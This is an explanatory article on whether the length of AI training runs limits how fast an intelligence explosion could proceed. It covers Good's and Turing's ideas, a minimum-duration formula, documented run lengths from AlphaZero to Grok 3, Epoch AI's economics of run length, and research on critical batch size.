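# Training time as a bound on how fast an intelligence explosion could unfold

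## What is the argument from training time?

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI systems. How fast it could be depends partly on how long new systems take to train. Present-day AI systems get most of their abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts the system until it performs well, and for the largest systems this takes months. If every better system requires such a training run, the length of the runs limits how fast AI can improve AI. Forecasters have used the length of training runs to estimate how soon a general AI could become broadly competent, and how quickly a chain of self-improving systems could advance.

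### Good's machine and its education

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

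Good expected the machine to need teaching before an intelligence explosion could start. In his earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, or for a little more money, of a baby Newton. They then "educate it and teach it its own construction", and only then ask it for a larger and more economical design. They would teach it by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. Alan Turing had made the same comparison in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where he argued that human intelligence reaches its potential only with suitable education and discussed educating simple machines by rewards and punishments.

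In the 1962 essay, Good guessed a date for the whole development (1978) but didn't say how long the education would take. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. If learning sped up in the same proportion, a twenty-year education would take between ten and eleven minutes. But Good also thought that the brain worked in parallel far more than any computer of his day, so we can infer very little about the length of the education from component speeds.

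### What happens during a training run

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those parameters, from its start to a usable model. In each update, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the errors, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce them, and makes all the changes together. The updates are sequential because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Within a single update, many chips can share the work. Engineers can also put more examples into each update and so need fewer updates, up to the critical batch size, beyond which adding more examples saves few further updates.

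Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text piece by piece, is the longest part of training a language model. Fine-tuning then steers the model into a role, such as answering questions helpfully. Eth and Davidson (2025) write in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months of continuous use of large data centres. Fine-tuning was far shorter when they wrote, though they saw signs that it was growing longer and more important.

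Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from which the system can learn. In self-play, a form of RL suited to games, the system practises against copies of itself. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules, played about five million games against itself in three days, and became stronger than the original AlphaGo, which had studied 30 million moves by human experts.

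"Three days" is wall-clock time, the time that passes on a clock or calendar. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A thousand chips working for ten hours and ten chips working for a thousand hours both use 10,000 chip-hours, but the first job finishes within a day and the second takes about six weeks. Work can also be counted in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run.

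A system's subjective time is how long a human would need to live through the same amount of experience. AlphaGo Zero played five million games of Go in training, at roughly nineteen a second. At an hour a game, a person would need about 570 years without sleep to play that many. Its sample efficiency, meaning the skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, was therefore poor by human standards, but its fast hardware makes this easy to miss if one looks only at calendar time. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) gives the simple example of a brain simulation running at ten times normal speed, which would go through 30 subjective years in three years of wall-clock time.

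### The premises

The argument from training time has three premises.

1. An AI system has to go through training before it is competent.
2. No arrangement of hardware or method can complete that training in less than some time T.
3. Each improved successor has to go through training too.

It follows that a line of successively better AI systems cannot advance by more than one generation per T. If T is three months, the line can pass through at most four generations in a year. The premises don't limit how much better each generation is, so the shorthand people tend to use, "progress cannot outrun T", is too loose. For example, if a made-up measure of ability starts at 2, four generations would raise it to 32 if each one doubled it, or to 65,536 if each one squared it.

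Toby Ord works out the general case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He uses "generation time" for the time one AI system takes to produce a better one. If generation time has a lower limit, there can be no finite-time singularity, in which growth passes every finite level before a fixed date, but growth can still be faster than any exponential.

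The limit also applies only along a single line of models, each of which helps design the next. A company with two data centres could start a second run while the first was half finished and release models twice as often, but each model would still have to finish training before it could help design its successor.

The claim about successors is the easiest of the three premises to doubt. Good suggested that a machine might improve gradually "by acquiring new equipment". Eth and Davidson list current ways to improve a system without a long training run, including better prompting, short fine-tuning and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). Retraining (training a new model from scratch so that it benefits from improved algorithms) may be the usual way to make a better system, but not the only one.

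People on both sides of the debate about speed have cited training times. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero's "sheer speed of capability gain" as support for a fast explosion. Others object that months of retraining per generation would slow an explosion down. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

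### Which training time?

Writers on the subject use "training time" for several different durations, and a figure for one of them may say little about the others.

Even if somebody discovered a learning method that could produce a general AI, the first system would still need time to go from a blank start to broad competence. Byrnes is referring to this wait when he asks whether engineers will be "twiddling their thumbs" for years while their training runs proceed. The delay occurs only once, because the system's owners can then copy the trained parameters to other machines in far less time than it took to learn them. Slow training would therefore postpone the arrival of general AI but would not set the pace of what came after.

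The speed of the explosion itself depends on how long each successor takes to produce, because that delay recurs with every generation. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about three months for training a new leading model, and much less for fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main run. Research also takes time, so a generation generally takes longer than its training run. Training time matters most in a software intelligence explosion, where better algorithms and training methods drive progress and the stock of chips is roughly fixed, because training is then the main delay in the loop. An explosion that depended on new chip factories would have to wait years for construction, so a few months of training would add little to the delay.

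An already trained system may also have to work in a field it does not know, such as an unfamiliar branch of law or a new laboratory technique. Starting from what it already knows, it might learn enough by reading, with no change to its parameters, or it might need practice and fine-tuning. The time this takes matters more for how soon AI could take over new kinds of work than for how soon it could build a better AI, unless the unfamiliar field is AI research.

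Pretraining time, the time a finished model needs to learn a new subject, and the time a system needs to learn a single game are easily confused. A model that took three months to pretrain would not necessarily need another three months to learn contract law, because pretraining also taught it grammar and general knowledge that it can now use. A three-day training run on Go also doesn't directly show how long a general system would need, though some have drawn that inference.

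### Ceilings and floors

If a laboratory trains a system in 90 days, the shortest possible time for training of that kind is 90 days or less. The result doesn't show that 80 days, or even eight, is impossible. The upper limit also applies only to comparable systems, so the time taken to train a Go system puts no upper limit on the time needed to train a broadly competent one.

The argument from training time depends on there being a minimum length for a training run. Records of long runs are weak evidence for such a minimum, because developers choose how long to train. Eth and Davidson describe the length of a run as a compromise between the value of finishing earlier, the price of computing power and the expected change in that price, among other things. They argue that in an explosion, models would go out of date so quickly that developers might accept much shorter runs. Records of long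 runs still provide some evidence. If several rich companies had strong reasons to finish sooner and none managed it, that would suggest a real obstacle, but we would then want to know what the obstacle was.

An argument for a minimum training time has to explain why no hardware or method could be faster. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which the only way to reach general AI is to have the model control a robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another, handling objects and talking with people. Even infinitely fast computers would not shorten that training. Byrnes thinks this scenario is highly unlikely, since he expects the model to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual environments, but it has the right form for such an argument because it includes both a process that has to happen in order and a reason why each step takes time.

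Some lower limits on training time hold only while the chips and the algorithm stay the same. A training run requires a certain amount of arithmetic, and a given stock of chips needs a minimum time to do it. This limit may be enough to slow a software intelligence explosion for a while, but it no longer holds once someone buys more chips or finds an algorithm that needs less arithmetic.

Simple arithmetic puts both kinds of limit into one formula:

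**duration ≥ the larger of (C ÷ R) and (S × t)**

Here C is the total FLOP in the run, R is the FLOP per second that the chips achieve in practice when working together, S is the number of sequential updates, and t is the shortest time in which one update can finish, however many chips share it. The run cannot end until the chips have done all the arithmetic and completed the last update in the chain, so whichever takes longer sets the minimum training time. The formula gives a lower bound because real runs also lose time to faults and other interruptions.

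As an example with invented round numbers, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP might use 10,000 chips that each deliver 10¹⁴ usable FLOP per second. Together the chips deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the arithmetic takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If the run consists of one million updates in sequence, and each needs at least four seconds, the updates take at least four million seconds, or about 46 days.

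| Chips | Arithmetic (C ÷ R) | Chain of updates (S × t) | Least possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 46 days | 116 days |
| 20,000 | 58 days | 46 days | 58 days |
| 40,000 | 29 days | 46 days | 46 days |

Doubling the number of chips halves the first term but doesn't change the second. With 10,000 chips, the arithmetic for each update takes ten seconds, and with 20,000 it takes five. With 40,000 it would take two and a half seconds, but the update still needs four, so the chips would be idle part of the time. Once the arithmetic takes less than four seconds, adding chips doesn't make the update faster.

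Money alone can therefore shrink the first term, provided that chips are for sale. The second term shrinks only if a change of method or faster machinery reduces the number of sequential updates, S, or the time each one takes, t. Anyone who claims that training has a minimum duration that buying chips can't reduce has to defend values for S and t. Experience that is slow to collect increases t. If every update had to wait for the result of an hour's work by a robot, ten thousand sequential updates would take nearly fourteen months on any number of chips.

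## How long do large training runs take, and what sets their length?

The training runs of well-known AI systems have lasted from nine hours to ten months. Runs of a few hours or days have produced superhuman board-game players, and the largest language models on record each took about three months to train.

The table lists some of the best-known runs. The durations and compute for the language models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training. GPUs (graphics processors) and TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) do most of the arithmetic.

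| System and date | Wall-clock time | Chips or compute | Experience or data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3 days | GPUs for the updates | 4.9 million games of Go | Stronger than the original AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run (2017) | 40 days | GPUs for the updates | 30 million games of Go | Superhuman at Go |
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 9 hours | 5,000 older and 64 newer TPUs | 44 million games | Passed the champion program Stockfish after 4 hours |
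| AlphaStar (January 2019) | 14 days | 16 TPUs per agent | Human games, then up to 200 years of play per agent | Beat a leading StarCraft II professional 5–0 |
| AlphaStar (October 2019) | 44 days | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 200 years of play per agent | Reached StarCraft II's top league |
| OpenAI Five (2018–19) | 10 months, including 180 days of training | Up to 1,536 GPUs for the updates | 45,000 years of Dota 2 | Beat the world champions |
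| Rerun (2019) | 2 months | About 512 GPUs for the updates | Self-play from scratch | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Text and images | General-purpose model |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 16 trillion tokens | General-purpose model |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Text and images | General-purpose model |
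| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 133 days | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 14 trillion tokens | General-purpose model |

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so each model's token count is roughly its training compute divided by six times its number of parameters (405 billion for Llama 3.1, 32 billion for EXAONE 4.0).

### Runs on board games and StarCraft

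Sources can disagree about how long even a single system took to train. Besides its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero had a longer one, which took 40 days and 30 million games according to the news report *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. Epoch AI lists 20 days, which matches neither run. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, the source of the table's figure of 4.9 million games, reports only four processors for AlphaGo Zero, but these were probably the chips the finished program used to play its matches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) mentions a machine with four TPUs for match play and GPUs for training the network.

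DeepMind's paper introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, with a separate copy for each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, judging by games played at one second a move. The run lasted nine hours in total, and the fully trained version then played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

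AlphaZero could train in nine hours only because thousands of chips worked at the same time. Its 5,064 chips did about 45,600 chip-hours of work, which would take one chip more than five years. In The Register's *Checkmate*, Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, put the figure at roughly two years, which is consistent with counting only the four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish. He also objected that Stockfish had much weaker hardware and an unusual time limit in the match, which is a fair objection to claims about AlphaZero's strength but doesn't affect how long the training took.

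All three copies of AlphaZero went through 700,000 updates, but training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. An update took about 0.05 seconds on average in chess and 0.17 in Go. Go probably took longer because training needed fresh games, and Go games were slower to generate. During training, AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds choosing each move in chess and 200 in Go.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players from recorded games, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). After this stage it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. The fourteen days cover only the next stage, in which many versions of the program (the agents in the table) played one another in a league. DeepMind reported in October 2019 that a later version had reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank. PC Gamer's *How a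 team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* and Epoch AI's table both give that version's training time as 44 days.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The longest and best-documented run in the table is that of OpenAI Five, which the AI company OpenAI built to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one continuous project from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

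OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself. According to *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019), it played about 45,000 years of games, at a rate of 250 years a day. All of this speed came from playing many games at once. Each game ran at about half its normal speed, because this let the computers run slightly more than twice as many in parallel.

At 250 years a day, it takes 180 days to reach 45,000 years, which matches the training time Berner and colleagues report. They attribute the difference between 180 days and ten months to restarts and to reverting to earlier versions. Epoch AI lists the run at 296 days, which is the full calendar span.

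By the time of the match against OG, the run had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The total includes only the GPUs that updated the parameters, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Choosing the players' actions and running the game each accounted for about another 30%, and supporting machinery accounted for the remaining 10%.

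The run was so long partly because OpenAI had no more chips to add. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost its matches at The International, the game's world championship, after a month and a half of training and about 10,000 years of play. The company was already using most of the project's computers to train this model, so, as it explained afterwards, it could add compute only by training for longer. The version that beat OG was trained with eight times as much compute as the version that lost.

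Meanwhile, Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, released new versions of the game, and the researchers added more of its features and altered the network. They made such changes about every two weeks. Training a new model each time would have cost too much and taken too long, so they carried the trained parameters over to the changed system, a process they called "surgery".

To add units to one layer of the network, for example, the researchers gave random values to the connections leading into the new units and set the connections leading out of them to zero. The larger network then played exactly as the old one had. As training continued, the outgoing connections moved away from zero and the new units began to contribute. In August 2018 the researchers used surgery to double the size of the network's memory component, which took the model from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.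 With other changes, such as new rules, they could not always make the new model match the old one exactly, so they accepted an approximate match. In April 2019 they moved the model to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before it played OG.

The researchers performed more than twenty surgeries. To find out how much time these had saved, they trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch using only the final version of the game and the code. Training began on 18 May 2019 and took two months. (The paper gives the end date as 12 June in one place and 12 July in another, but only July fits a two-month run.) It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute of the original run. By the end, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, and was still improving when the researchers stopped it.

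A system of this kind can therefore learn Dota 2 in far less than ten months, since Rerun took two months on about a third of the GPUs that OpenAI Five had used at its peak. But the researchers could not have run Rerun first, because they learned from the original run what the final code and settings should be. They roughly estimate that the project would have taken 40 months if they had started again after each of the twenty major surgeries, though they add that in practice they would have made fewer changes. Surgery also left OpenAI Five weaker, since it levelled off below the standard that Rerun reached.

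### Language models

Six of the models in Epoch AI's table used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and their durations are remarkably similar.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 92 days |
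| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta AI | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days |

Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much compute as training GPT-4 but five fewer days, so all of the extra compute must have come from using more chips or faster ones.

A training run can be long because the developer has limited hardware, even if the model takes relatively little compute to train. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute published in 2023, took 180 days, twice as long as Meta's Llama 3.1, although it used a tenth of the compute. EXAONE 4.0, from LG AI Research, took 133 days and used even less compute. Both developers performed the computation at an average rate at least 20 times lower than Meta's.

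There is little public information about run lengths, and it seems to be getting scarcer. Epoch AI's table has training times for 28 models published in 2023, ten in 2024 and three in 2025, though delays in collecting the data may explain part of the fall. The last entry dates from July 2025, so the table has nothing on the leading models of 2026. It also gives only one duration per model and does not separate pretraining from any later reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it whether the later stages now add weeks or months.

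### How long should a run last?

A developer can train for longer to get a better model, but the chips it started with become outdated in the meantime. The Epoch AI report *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to calculate the longest run that makes economic sense.

In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed sum of money and wants the best possible model by a deadline, T. On some starting date, S, it buys chips, and it uses them without a break until the deadline. Chips get better over time, so that the computing power one dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g:

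**H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)**

Here H₀ is the computing power that a dollar buys today. The total computation per dollar is this power multiplied by the length of the run:

**F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

To find the best starting date, we differentiate F with respect to S and set the result to zero:

**H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0**

The first part can't be zero, so the bracket must be. The best length, T − S, is therefore **1/g**.

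Delaying the start by one day means the chips will be slightly better, by a proportion that depends only on g. It also makes the run a day shorter, which hardly matters for a ten-year run but matters a great deal for a week-long one. Waiting another day increases the total computation as long as the run is longer than 1/g. Once the run is shorter than that, the lost day removes more computation than the better chips add.

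Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. This makes g about 0.281 a year and the best length about three and a half years, though hardly anyone trains a model for that long. If algorithms are also improving or the budget is growing, developers have more reason to start late, and the best run becomes shorter. In the basic version of the calculation, the growth rate of each is added to g.

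The table gives the limits at the original rates, as later corrected, and at the rates that a 2023 test of the calculation used.

| What improves while the developer waits | Original rates | 2023 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 42.6 months | 42.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 14.6 months | 9.96 months |
| Chips and budget | 9.12 months | 9.12 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.49 months | 5.4 months |

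Sevilla and colleagues estimated budget growth from the compute used in large training runs, which had been doubling every 6.3 months. They subtracted the part of this growth due to better chips and attributed the rest to higher spending. For algorithmic progress, they used a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. They considered this the most uncertain number in the calculation and thought that progress in language models might be faster. The later estimate of algorithmic progress was higher, which is why two of the limits fell. Older discussions may cite a limit of 2.52 months for the last row, which was an error in an early copy of *The longest training run* that Epoch AI corrected in June 2023.

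These limits assume that the developer buys all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it can spend extra money as it arrives, so it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget. If chips improve and the budget grows but algorithms don't improve, the limit goes back up to about three and a half years. Algorithms are harder to replace during a run, since the developer more or less commits to a training method at the start. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a calculation for a developer that can add chips during the run but has to keep its original algorithm. At the original rates, the longest worthwhile run for such a developer is 10.2 months.

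All of these figures are upper limits on how long a run can last and still be worth the money, and they do not prevent a developer from finishing in a week. A shorter run does get less computation for the same money. By the same calculation, a run that lasts a fraction x of the best length gets x × e^(1−x) times as much computation as a run of the best length.

| Length, compared with the best | Computation for the same money |
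|---|---|
| The best length | 100% |
| Half | 82% |
| A quarter | 53% |
| A tenth | 25% |

A developer could therefore halve the length of its training run and lose less than a fifth of the computation. It would need more chips running at once, but it could buy newer ones.

The case for short runs is even stronger for developers who rent their chips. If they could rent any number of chips for any length of time, their best option would be to wait until just before the deadline and then train on a very large number of the newest chips. In practice, spreading a run over more chips stops helping at some point, partly because of the critical batch size. Sevilla and colleagues did not study renting in depth, because they focused mainly on the largest models and some of the top developers owned their hardware.

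### Do developers actually choose this way?

In 2023, a student in a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team checked the calculation against past training runs in *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. The student started with 746 runs from Epoch AI's datasets, but only 95 were usable because most of the records did not include a duration. The student also asked many AI researchers how they decided on the length of a run. Many did not reply, and many of those who did said they could not disclose it.

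The longest of the 95 runs took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds the 5.4-month limit but none of the others. It was almost certainly OpenAI Five, because the run is dated 2019 and 4,320 hours is exactly the 180 days that OpenAI Five trained. If we count all 296 calendar days instead of only the days of training, the run also exceeds the 9.12-month limit.

The author then tested whether developers behave as the calculation assumes. Developers who timed their runs to benefit from better hardware would mostly have used recent chips, but the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date and provided about half as much computing power per dollar as the best chip on sale. Larger runs were similar. Among those that used more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the average GPU was three years out of date.

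A second test used the total computation each run got per dollar. If developers were already choosing the best length, training for longer would not have got them much more computation per dollar. In the data, longer runs got far more, though this is partly true by definition because the measure is computing power per dollar multiplied by time. The result still suggests that most runs were well short of the best length.

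Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the author that they and other researchers do not plan this way. Chips improve in large jumps, and neither new chips nor new training methods are predictable enough to schedule a run around. New chips come out only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same ones.

The author was more than 95% confident that the calculation does not describe how researchers have chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it would remain a poor description. The author still found most of the limits plausible, and suggested a cruder limit of about six months for runs before 2030, based only on the longest run so far.

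Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that the calculation is useful even if developers don't do it, because whoever happens to train for close to the best length will produce the largest model at the time, and the others will fall behind. The 2023 data can't really test this. In that data, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP counted as large, but GPT-4 used about 200,000 times as much, and ordinary research groups using old GPUs may be a poor guide to how companies competing for first place behave.

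The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the calculation includes the full price of the chips in the cost of a single run, as if they became worthless the day it ended. But a company can use the chips for its next model or rent them out. A short run then uses only a small share of their useful life, so the developer has less reason to make it longer.

If so, the length of a run depends mainly on how much compute developers put into one model and how many chips they give it. OpenAI Five trained for longer because its developers wanted more compute and had no more chips to spare. The price of finishing sooner also matters, as Eth and Davidson point out, and so do hardware failures. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 machines, it could not go more than a day or two without a failure interrupting training, according to a logbook that Sevilla and colleagues cite. They expect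 such problems to favour shorter runs.

### Are runs getting longer?

Training time for notable models of all kinds has grown by about 20% a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. It has grown faster for the largest language models. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) studied 38 models published since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time grew by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years.

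They also updated the limit on the length of worthwhile runs. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 35% a year. They left out rising budgets because they thought developers could add new chips during a run. This gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs continued to lengthen at the same rate, they would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

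The six largest runs in Epoch AI's table do not follow this trend. Training time rose from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023, then stayed at around three months for the next two years. Six runs is a small sample, and the 40% trend comes from a larger one, but developers may have stopped lengthening their runs well before they reached the limit. With Emberson and Edelman's growth rates, and after allowing for better algorithms, a 90-day run gets about two-thirds of the computation that an 8.6-month run would get for the same money. The remaining third may not be worth waiting another five or six months.

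Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If developers stop lengthening their runs, training compute will grow more slowly unless they use more chips in each run, either by building data centres faster or by spreading a run across several.

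## How far can more hardware shorten a training run?

AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run used about five years of chip time, because 5,000 chips played its training games in parallel. Silver and colleagues report 44 million games, which is 8,800 per chip, or one every 3.7 seconds. At 40 milliseconds a move, 3.7 seconds is enough for about 90 moves, counting both players. That is a normal length for a chess game, so each chip was playing roughly one game at a time.

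With 44 million chips, AlphaZero could have played all its training games at once, one per chip, in about four seconds. It would have learned very little, though, because the untrained network, which plays more or less at random, would have played every game. In the real run, the network was updated 700,000 times in sequence, so a stronger network played the later games. The minimum length of a run therefore depends on how far extra chips can reduce the number of updates and the time each one takes.

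### How chips share an update

The usual way to divide the work of an update is data parallelism, in which each chip handles some of the examples in the batch.

1. Every chip starts with an identical copy of the model's parameters.
2. Each chip takes its own share of the batch, runs the model on those examples and measures the errors.
3. Each chip calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number for each parameter. The number tells how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly.
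4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip makes the same change to its copy of the parameters, and the next update can start.

Splitting a batch across many chips gives the same result as processing it on one enormous chip, because the average over the whole batch can be computed from the averages over equal parts. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, point out that this works for any network whose total error is a sum over examples. Extra chips can either divide the same batch into smaller parts, so that each update finishes sooner, or take on the same number of examples per chip, which makes the batch larger and may reduce the number of updates the model needs.

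### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is a sample of the data, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient for all the data. An opinion poll is also an estimate from a sample. Going from ten respondents to a hundred makes a poll far more accurate, but going from a million to ten million barely changes the result.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. When batches are small, most of each update is noise. The errors cancel out over many updates, but the computer could do nearly as well by pooling the examples into one larger batch and taking one larger step. When batches are very large, any two of them give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch costs twice as much computation and barely improves the update. For a batch of size B, the progress made by one well-tuned update is roughly

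**progress = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + N ÷ B)**

The noise scale, N, measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary compared with the average gradient. A batch one tenth the size of N gives 9% of the greatest possible progress per step, a batch equal to N gives 50%, and a batch ten times N gives 91%.

For a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a relation between the number of updates and the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance:

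**(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1**

S is the number of updates and E is the number of examples. S_min is the number of updates the model would need if batches could be unlimited in size, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with very small batches. A developer can get close to either minimum but can't reach both in the same run. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min.

Since E is the batch size multiplied by S, we can solve the relation for any batch size. If b is the batch size divided by the critical batch size, then

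**S = S_min × (1 + 1/b) and E = E_min × (1 + b)**

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

Suppose that a model needs at least 100,000 updates and that 1,000 chips can complete each update in ten seconds at the critical batch size. If the developer increases the batch size and adds chips in proportion, each update still takes ten seconds.

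| Batch size, compared with critical | Chips | Updates | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1,100,000 | 127 days | 306,000 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 200,000 | 23 days | 556,000 |
| Ten times | 10,000 | 110,000 | 12.7 days | 3,060,000 |
| A hundred times | 100,000 | 101,000 | 11.7 days | 28,100,000 |

Going from 100 chips to 1,000 makes the run five and a half times as fast and costs less than twice as much. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it less than twice as fast and costs five and a half times as much. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 saves one day and uses another 25 million chip-hours. However large the batch, the run needs at least 100,000 updates of ten seconds each, which take 11.6 days.

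The critical batch size is a compromise between time and cost, so a run at that size still takes twice as long as the minimum. A developer in a hurry could use a much larger batch. The shortest possible duration, S × t, should therefore be calculated with S = S_min, and how close a run gets to that limit depends on how much the developer spends.

### How large can batches be?

McCandlish and colleagues measured the critical batch size by training networks on each task with many batch sizes. For each batch size, they searched for the best learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They recorded how many updates and examples each network needed to reach various levels of performance, then fitted the curve above to the results. The curve fitted well in most cases, but the critical batch sizes varied enormously.

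| Task | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 images | 200 images |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 700 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 frames | 400–8,000 frames |
| Dota 2, one player against one | 50,000 frames | 3 million frames |
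| Dota 2, five players against five | Not measured | Over 8 million frames (estimate) |

The last figure is weaker than the others. Trying many batch sizes on the full game would have cost too much, so McCandlish and colleagues treated the batch size chosen by OpenAI's Dota team as a lower limit. They did take the full measurement for the one-against-one game, and the result was ten times as large as the noise scale had suggested.

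McCandlish and colleagues expected harder tasks to allow larger batches, because the examples differ more from one another and a small sample represents them less well. A game between two full Dota teams, for instance, has far more possible situations than a duel in one part of the map. Dota's noise scale was about a thousand times that of the Atari games, but training a Dota player did not take a thousand times as many updates. They suggested that chips might therefore be able to do much of the extra computation for more powerful models in parallel. If so, a system could need a thousand times as much experience but take far less than a thousand times as long to train.

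Shallue and colleagues tested the same idea at about the same time, with less theory and more data. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. In every combination, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of updates needed in proportion, then reduced it by less and less, and finally not at all. The batch size at which the reductions stopped varied widely, and depended more on the network and algorithm than on the dataset. Adding momentum, a common technique in which each update also carries over part of the previous ones, allowed much larger batches than training without it.

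Shallue and colleagues found no evidence for some researchers' warning that large batches produce worse models even when training appears to go well. They traced many of the disagreements between earlier studies to how those studies had tuned their settings and how much computation they had allowed at each batch size.

Both papers date from 2018 and cover small networks. The only language model that McCandlish and colleagues measured was a single-layer LSTM, an older design, so a direct comparison with GPT-4 would be risky.

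### Later measurements on language models

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, studied models closer to present ones, though still with only 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes it hard to tell whether model size or the amount of text allows larger batches. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the two separately. With the amount of text fixed, their fitted curve gives a critical batch size only about 20% higher for a model eight times as large. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the same increase in model size raised the critical batch size by a factor of about 2.6.

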